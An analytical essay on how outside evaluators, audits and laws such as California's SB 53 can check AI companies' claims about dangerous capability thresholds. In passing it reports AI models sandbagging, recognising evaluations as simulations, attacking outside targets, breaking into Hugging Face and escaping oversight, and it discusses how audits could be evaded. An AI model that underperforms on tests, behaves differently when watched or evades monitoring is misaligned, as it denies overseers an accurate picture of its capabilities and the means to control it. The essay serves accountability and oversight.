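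If Heron's true effect were just under 15 points, this rule would give a false positive about 2.5% of the time. If the true effect were just over 15, the rule would miss a real crossing about as often. For a hacking test, the company should also give the share of reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic's first announcement of Mythos did not include this figure.

Suppose that 22 novices succeed with Heron instead of 40 or 12. The estimate is 12 points, with an interval from 2 to 22, so the company has to add the safeguards because it can't rule out that Heron crosses the threshold. Running a small trial wouldn't let the company avoid the safeguards either. With only 20 people in each group and two successes in both, Heron would appear to give no help, but the interval would still reach about 19 points.

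A company that wanted to look powerful might run a small trial so that it could announce that it "cannot rule out" a crossing. The company therefore has to report the estimate of zero beside those words. The rule also can't detect poor elicitation, so an outsider still has to judge whether two days of training were enough. The choice of 15 points is a judgment about how much added danger is acceptable. People can dispute it, but the company can't quietly change it after the results come in.

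### Definitions that age within months

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Any threshold defined as a benchmark score will have this problem. Heron's threshold would not, because it would still make sense if every novice with the model succeeded. A company can keep a threshold's wording fixed and replace the tests as models outgrow them. If it runs the old and new tests on the same model before switching, readers can tell whether a change in the result came from the model or from the test.

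Limits on a test can go out of date too. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that without a cap on tokens, models would succeed so often that the institute could no longer reliably estimate how long a task the models could handle. A report should therefore state the cap, and a higher score under a higher cap shouldn't be taken as evidence of a better model.

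The baseline is harder to keep fixed. If ordinary tools improve a great deal, comparing a new model with the tools of 2023 will eventually overstate how much it adds to the help people could get elsewhere. But dropping the old baseline brings back risk creep. A company could add a third group to its trial, with the best tools now available, and publish both comparisons. Heron's developer would need another 100 volunteers to do this.

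Publishing a fixed test also lets a company train its model to do well, or badly, on that test. Hidden questions make this harder. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US programme, announced in July 2026, that scores models on data their developers can't see. The programme doesn't yet cover language, which is one of the subjects NIST plans to add.

### Details that could help an attacker

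Some details of a test are dangerous to publish, such as a working procedure for making a pathogen or the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore sets out three levels of disclosure. The full brief, from March 2025, asks for one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. STREAM doesn't penalize a company for withholding sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

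The objection justifies withholding much less than companies leave out. Heron's announcement withholds only the organism and the procedure, and an attacker would learn nothing useful from the number of volunteers, the confidence interval or the 15-point rule. Knowing what evidence would have changed a company's mind wouldn't help an attacker either, yet none of the three system cards from 2025 included it.

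Companies have other reasons for secrecy, such as keeping test questions out of later models' training data and protecting commercially valuable elicitation methods. A company should state which reason applies to each omission, because a detail can be useful to competitors without being dangerous to the public. If it can't publish its test plan yet, it can publish a hash of the plan before testing, much as Anthropic published hashes of its write-ups of software flaws. An outside reviewer who later sees the plan can confirm that the company didn't rewrite it to suit the result.

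## Choosing who checks and what access they need

"Independent evaluation" can describe very different arrangements. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has given office space and access to its internal systems to six people from METR. A reader needs to know who did the checking, what they saw, and whether the company could cut anything from their report.

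### The checkers in late 2026

| Checker | Who pays | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | The UK government | Some models before release, and some with safeguards off | Contract terms mostly confidential |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The US government, through NIST | Some models before release, if the company agrees | Contract terms mostly confidential |
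| METR | Donors | From a single internal report up to near-employee access at Anthropic | Varies by project, from redacting evidence to a full veto |
| Apollo Research | Donors and fees from AI companies | Short periods with models before release | Contract terms mostly confidential |

Outside evaluators are small organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models. AISI had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and CAISI had much less. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo had 15 to 20.

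AISI and CAISI don't rely on company fees, but they need a company's consent to test its model before release. Their governments may also want to stay on good terms with AI companies. In July 2025, for example, the UK government signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered possible investment in data centres as well as cooperation with AISI.

Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, so outsiders can rarely check what a company is allowed to cut from their reports. Published findings give some indirect evidence. For example, AISI reported after Astra's launch that the model attacked outside targets more often than its predecessors, so OpenAI either couldn't block an unflattering result or chose not to.

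METR discloses more about its terms, which have varied a lot. In August 2025 it stated that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. In early 2026 it ran a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A similar statement is worth looking for in any outside report.

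In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as its own risk assessors can, and that the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

However, Anthropic can still redact material, and it redacted most of the key evidence in the November assessment of its research speed. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic didn't use its right to veto or redact the October review of misalignment risk, perhaps because Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only the internal risk report and so had less confidential information to reveal. Deeper access can make an evaluator's conclusion more reliable but harder for the public to check.

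There are also newer checkers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help large companies adopt Claude. Readers should know about this partnership, though it doesn't disqualify Accenture's work.

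AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, was set up to develop standards for audits and doesn't aim to carry them out itself. It founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 with METR, SecureBio, RAND and four others. Under the forum's first standard, AEF-1, evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and any limits on their access or on what they may publish.

### Six questions about independence

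1. Who chose the checker? Suppose three honest evaluators each have a 20% chance of wrongly endorsing a claim. A company that privately tries all three, and publishes only a favourable report, has about a 49% chance of getting at least one wrong endorsement. Readers should ask whether anyone else was hired and never mentioned.
2. Who pays, and for what else? Payment shouldn't depend on the result, but an evaluator may also hope for future work. In other fields, auditors treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. Consulting work is another risk. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.
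3. How long did they have? Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and often only days. Slow connections, software faults and model updates in the middle of a test can use up much of that.
4. What could they see? To judge what a model can do, they need a version without safeguards. To judge the company's reasoning, they need its internal test results, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They also need a way to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, and a promise that the company won't train on their questions.
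5. What could they publish? A company has good reason to correct errors and protect secrets. The evaluator should still be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion and to disclose that the company made cuts.
6. What happens if the report is bad? A US oversight board inspects the work of financial auditors and can bar them from the profession. An AI evaluator that does careless work mostly risks its reputation.

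Few current arrangements would pass all six. AISI does well on payment, and METR does well on access at Anthropic, but neither can require a company to grant access.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous checking by outsiders, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Even excellent testing of a public chatbot therefore doesn't qualify. The auditor verifies the company's safety and security claims and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards.

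They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Skills that need strong elicitation, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
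| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings, records of computing use, detailed safety documents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
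| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors trust most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. At AAL-3, they watch major training runs and releases as they happen. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a rich and determined cheat, and the paper compares it to verifying an arms control treaty.

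In January 2026, the authors rated the best current practice at AAL-1. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at that level. Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for that review. The authors expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. METR's new access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, at least in what its staff can see.

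Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and other evaluators, which stand to gain if companies commission more audits. But the paper openly acknowledges that the lower levels prove little. It also warns that an audit can be right about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company. The auditors may check a public model while staff use a riskier one internally, or the company may loosen a filter soon after the audit. The paper therefore recommends that each audit list the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change.

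### Inflated and deflated claims need different audits

An AAL-1 audit can often catch an inflated claim. If a company announces that its model can break into a hardened browser, the auditor can ask for a demonstration on a fresh copy of the browser. A company telling the truth would want to help, so a failure after an honest attempt would suggest that the claim was inflated. To find out whether the company picked its best results from many attempts, the auditor probably needs AAL-2, which includes the records of other tests.

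A precautionary designation is harder to check, because testing the model can't show whether the company is really uncertain. An AAL-2 auditor could read the internal assessments and ask staff what they believed at the time. If the testers had privately concluded that the model was far below the threshold, those records should show it.

Deflated claims generally need deeper audits, because the company has no reason to help the auditor find more. An AAL-1 audit would catch a dangerous skill that shows up in standard tests, but not one that appears only under strong elicitation. At AAL-2, auditors can remove the safeguards, run their own demanding tests and look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. This should catch a company that tested lazily, but one that hides a stronger model could still pass. Catching that company would take AAL-3, where auditors account for its computing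 power. If it also falsified its computing records, only AAL-4 would be likely to expose it.

So today's audits are better suited to catching companies that exaggerate their models' capabilities than companies that hide them. This is unfortunate because hidden capabilities are usually more dangerous.

### Outside review in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is so heavily redacted that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is redacted that heavily.

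Williams and Freund objected to how narrow these conditions were in version 3.0. Another weakness of the trigger is that if Anthropic understates a model's research ability, the model doesn't count as "highly capable", and the company avoids the compulsory review that might have caught the understatement.

Version 3.2, in force since 29 April 2026, lets the Trust request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, even when the trigger doesn't apply. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic must also get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. However, a review the Trust requests can be private, so the public might never learn its findings.

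Anthropic's rules for reviewers in version 3.4 are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company. The people doing the review and their superiors can't be related to, live with or be romantically involved with Anthropic staff. Reviewers should get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. They may finish after the board has decided, though Anthropic hopes to change that.

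There appears to be no public record of the Trust using its power to request a review. METR's reviews of the August risk report don't show that the compulsory trigger works, because Anthropic had concluded that its models were below the research threshold.

Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months. The next is due by February 2027 and could test the trigger for outside review. The policy's definition of "highly capable" refers to a model, but Anthropic's November declaration was about the company's overall direction. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold as a company without having any model that requires an outside review. The Trust could settle the matter by asking for a review.

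### The panel that would have ruled on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to let outsiders decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. A great deal of money depended on the answer, because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, and some of those rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies tried to define the term. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. According to documents reported in 2024, the companies had settled on a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits, which is measurable but an odd way to define intelligence.

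In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's announcement didn't explain who would choose the experts or what standard they would apply.

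OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a strong reason to dispute it. A ruling is more likely to be honest when two well-informed parties have opposite interests, because each can point out flaws in the other's evidence. When a company assigns a capability tier, there is usually nobody in Microsoft's position. The public may bear the risk if the company gets the tier wrong, but it has no say in the decision and can't see the evidence.

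The panel never became important. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and process were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products became non-exclusive and runs through 2032. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research rights, so the experts may still have some role under the contract, but the revenue share no longer depends on them. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft didn't change when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" that September.

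### Lessons from credit ratings and car emissions

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Until around 1970, the agencies mostly sold their ratings to investors, but then they began charging the companies whose debt they graded. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could show a deal to several agencies and hire one that offered a good grade. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received that grade in 2006.

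Payment by issuers explains only part of this. The agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, and ordinary corporate bond ratings held up much better even though issuers paid for those too. But a few large banks supplied much of the mortgage business, so losing one was costly. AI evaluators have even fewer potential clients. An evaluator whose only income was equal payments from five AI companies would get 20% from each, which is above the usual warning level.

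An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, though random assignment works only if there are enough qualified evaluators.

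Volkswagen diesels passed official emissions tests in the laboratory but polluted far more on the road. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported measurements from two of these cars driven on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its software recognised the official test and fully turned on the pollution controls only then. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

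An AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to, and Astra often identified AISI's exercises as likely simulations. To test a model in conditions closest to normal use, evaluators can open ordinary accounts without telling the company and check whether the safeguards work as described. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would spoil this kind of test. They also note that researchers who try it may break the terms of use and lose their accounts, so they want companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing. Evaluators still need special access to measure what a model would do with its safeguards off.

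### Too few evaluators, too many secrets

If every leading developer asked for an audit at the highest level, existing evaluators couldn't do them all. Brundage and colleagues think these evaluators could probably cover the lower levels widely by drawing on university researchers and large professional firms. Recruiting from the AI companies would be quicker, but many of the people with the right skills own shares in those companies. As a compromise, the paper proposes barring shareholders from leading an audit but letting them do narrow technical work if they disclose their holdings. That seems reasonable for now, though a lead auditor who doesn't understand the technical work could end up approving it without being able to check it.

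Giving evaluators access risks leaking company secrets, and a training method could be worth a fortune to a rival. Other industries limit this risk with company-owned laptops, supervised rooms and contracts that penalise leaks. Anthropic and AISI have also tested technology that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. These methods make it safer to show evidence to evaluators, but they don't help the public see it. The paper suggests giving the full report to the board, and in some cases to regulators, and sending disputes over redactions to arbitration.

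Cost is the weakest objection to audits for the largest companies. Anthropic could easily afford a few million dollars a year for them after its share sale. The expense would be a much greater burden for a small developer, and any developer may object to the delay and the demands on its staff.

The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators depend on the companies for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

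The point about authority is correct, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But METR appears to have kept its independence. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and still got deeper access in October, and in November it publicly questioned the company's finding that its models were below the research threshold. However, METR has agreed each time that the overall risk was low, so nobody knows how Anthropic would respond if METR judged a model too dangerous just before its launch. Anthropic could make its response more predictable by signing a multi-year contract, giving up the right to cancel it early, and letting METR announce any loss of access.

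## Making false or missing claims costly

METR can publicly disagree with a company, but it can't fine the company. Several laws now allow governments, and sometimes investors, to make a company pay for making a false claim about a threshold or for omitting a claim.

| Law | Exaggerated claim | Understated or missing claim | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Covered if it concerns catastrophic risk or the company's framework | Covered on the same terms, along with missing reports | $1 million per violation |
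| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Same | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Same | Same, along with skipping the yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | Covered in what the company tells the European Commission | Same, along with refusing access to a model | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
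| US securities law | Covered if it misleads investors | Covered if it misleads investors | Investors' losses, plus government penalties |
| US consumer law | Covered if it misleads customers | Mostly covers false assurances of safety | Varies by state |

### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

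A large company therefore can't lawfully release a model without saying anything about those assessments. For models it uses only in-house, it sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages that risk, and about whether it follows its framework. The ban covers both exaggeration and understatement, but the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A company that inflates a hacking score to impress banks may not have made a statement about catastrophic risk. But if it falsely announces that a model meets its top tier,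 it has probably misstated how it applied its framework, which the ban covers.

Statements are exempt if they were reasonable and made in good faith. This should protect most precautionary designations. A below-threshold finding based on weak elicitation is less protected, because a court could find that the company believed its tests but was unreasonable to rely on them.

California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but most categories of incident require someone to have been hurt. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers had narrowed some of them to incidents that cause harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

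The law's whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A tester who knows that a reassuring result was shaky can report it to the Attorney General, and the company can't retaliate. A marketing writer whose boss tells them to exaggerate would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this, including the ban on misleading statements, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" its thresholds, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. A new state office can write further rules, so New York could eventually demand clearer thresholds. But the act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois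 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

### Audits in Illinois and testing in Europe

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that its audits start a year later. Every large developer must then hire an outside auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, and the developer must post the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days.

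The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework. The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, so an audit at the lowest assurance level might be enough. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a consulting firm could audit a company with which it has a large business partnership.

The EU's AI Act goes further and lets a regulator test the model itself. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. They also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, and to bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown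 to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information or for refusing access to a model it wants to evaluate. Those particular rules don't cover what the company tells its customers.

### Eight minutes of revenue

A company with $500 million in annual revenue, just enough to count as large, takes in the equivalent of the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation in about 18 hours. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or about $1 million every eight minutes. At that rate, it would take in the equivalent of the $3 million maximum penalty for later violations in New York and Illinois in 23 minutes.

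California's lawmakers cut their maximum fine from $10 million. New York originally set $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. Even $30 million would have been less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue. The EU's limit rises with a company's revenue, and at Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

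Even a small fine can hurt a company if it comes with an official finding that the company misled people about safety, because customers and investors will read the finding. This penalty is only possible if someone first proves the violation.

### The Midas Project's complaints

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. But Sam Altman called it the first model that "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported that day. His claim slightly overstates what the card supports, and the good-faith exception would almost certainly excuse it.

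In the complaint that followed, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for a model at this tier, in case the model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release. If the group was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

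*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the extra protections applied only when high hacking skill came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. It had concluded from indirect tests and staff judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

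The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, who read the same documents, wrote that the rule "doesn’t look ambiguous to me". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to be no public record of a fine or ruling over this model. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, after the Hugging Face attack, safety experts again questioned whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard.

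SB 53 excuses reasonable good-faith statements, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. OpenAI gained something close to one by arguing that its framework's wording is unclear. To win a case, the Attorney General would have to prove that the framework required the protections, and the main evidence is the framework itself, which OpenAI wrote. The law also requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but a company can avoid this by calling the change a clarification.

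A vague framework is safer for a company than a precise one. Courts often read an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, and a legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks. A company would then have a reason to remove ambiguities before releasing a model.

In September, the Midas Project made a stronger complaint, alleging at least three violations during 2026. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the compliance document it published in May, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no such tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra. The company said it was "confident" that it complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

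This complaint depends much less on interpretation. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, SB 53 required it to summarise the results when it released the models. If it didn't assign them, it appears to have broken its framework. OpenAI could argue that the tests in its system cards amount to the same assessment, but the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, and readers can see that the tiers are missing.

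### Misleading investors and customers

US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about facts a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors usually have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, but a company can be liable for an honest mistake in a prospectus. Vague praise such as "most intelligent" is usually safe because nobody can prove it false, while a claim that a model meets a defined threshold is easier to test.

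American regulators have punished several companies for exaggerating their AI. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. A year later, the commission and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. They allege that human workers did nearly all of that work. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000 to settle a case in which the Federal Trade Commission said the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

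All of these products allegedly did less than their makers claimed, and investigators could establish that by examining how they worked. Exaggerating danger is harder to punish, because nobody can easily disprove a general warning such as the "existential risks" in Anthropic's prospectus. The company's statement that it had met its threshold for automated research is more specific, and investors who relied on it could sue if it was false.

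Investors could claim much more than any state fine. If a false statement in Anthropic's prospectus came to light and the shares fell from the $83 offer price to $73 because of it, buyers of the 980 million shares could in principle claim up to $9.8 billion.

Securities law can also reach a company that understates what its model can do. Suppose a company hides that a model has reached a tier that requires a pause. When the truth comes out, the company has to stop work, its shares fall, and anyone who bought them in the meantime has grounds to sue. Calling the finding an opinion may not protect the company, because the US Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion in a securities filing can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that tells investors it believes its model is below a threshold should therefore also tell them if it thinks the model is almost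 as likely to be above it.

Consumer law covers promises to the public. In August 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general said that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued in November, alleging in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

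The complaint's first page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of a million misled users counted as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. This older law against deceiving the public may therefore be a greater threat to an AI company than SB 53, which was written for AI companies.

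### When penalties discourage honesty

Suppose that declaring a tier would oblige a company to spend $200 million on safeguards. If the company hides that its model has reached the tier, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million for one violation, so on those numbers it saves money by hiding even if exposure is certain. To remove the incentive, the fine has to be at least the cost of the safeguards divided by the chance of exposure, which is $1 billion at a 20% chance and $250 million at an 80% chance.

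Any law that makes declaring a tier more burdensome, without making a hidden crossing easier to find, strengthens the incentive to deflate in the earlier payoff example. If a state required an extra $100 million of safeguards from any company that declared its top tier, the fine needed to remove that incentive at a 20% chance of exposure would rise to $1.5 billion. A bigger fine for breaking the tier's rules could also backfire, since a company that never declares the tier is less likely to face those rules. Compulsory testing works better because the company can't decide whether anyone checks. Illinois partly avoids the problem because its audit applies to every large developer, whatever tiers it has declared.

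The ban on misleading statements may also make companies talk less, because an executive who refuses to discuss catastrophic risk in an interview can't say anything false about it. The reports that companies must publish with new models limit how much information the public would lose, but it could still lose the early warnings that executives now volunteer about unreleased models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes federal legislation that would make more of the checking compulsory. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Without an outside judge of what counts as "much stronger",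 this rule would give companies a new reason to describe their models as only slightly better.

CAISI still needs a company's consent to test a model before release, but the federal government can intervene in other ways. *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), a June briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a "federal suspension" of Claude Mythos 5 soon after its launch. But suspending a model after launch doesn't give companies a standard to meet beforehand, and it could discourage them from announcing dangerous capabilities.

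Critics object that compulsory checks favour the largest companies, which is part of the regulatory-capture charge against Amodei. OpenAI faced the same suspicion in August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

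A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its current pace. But a basic $600,000 audit would cost the smaller company about 0.1%, and the state laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from most of their requirements. That exemption answers much of the objection but leaves a gap in safety. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. A public fund for testing could close the gap without making small developers pay for it.
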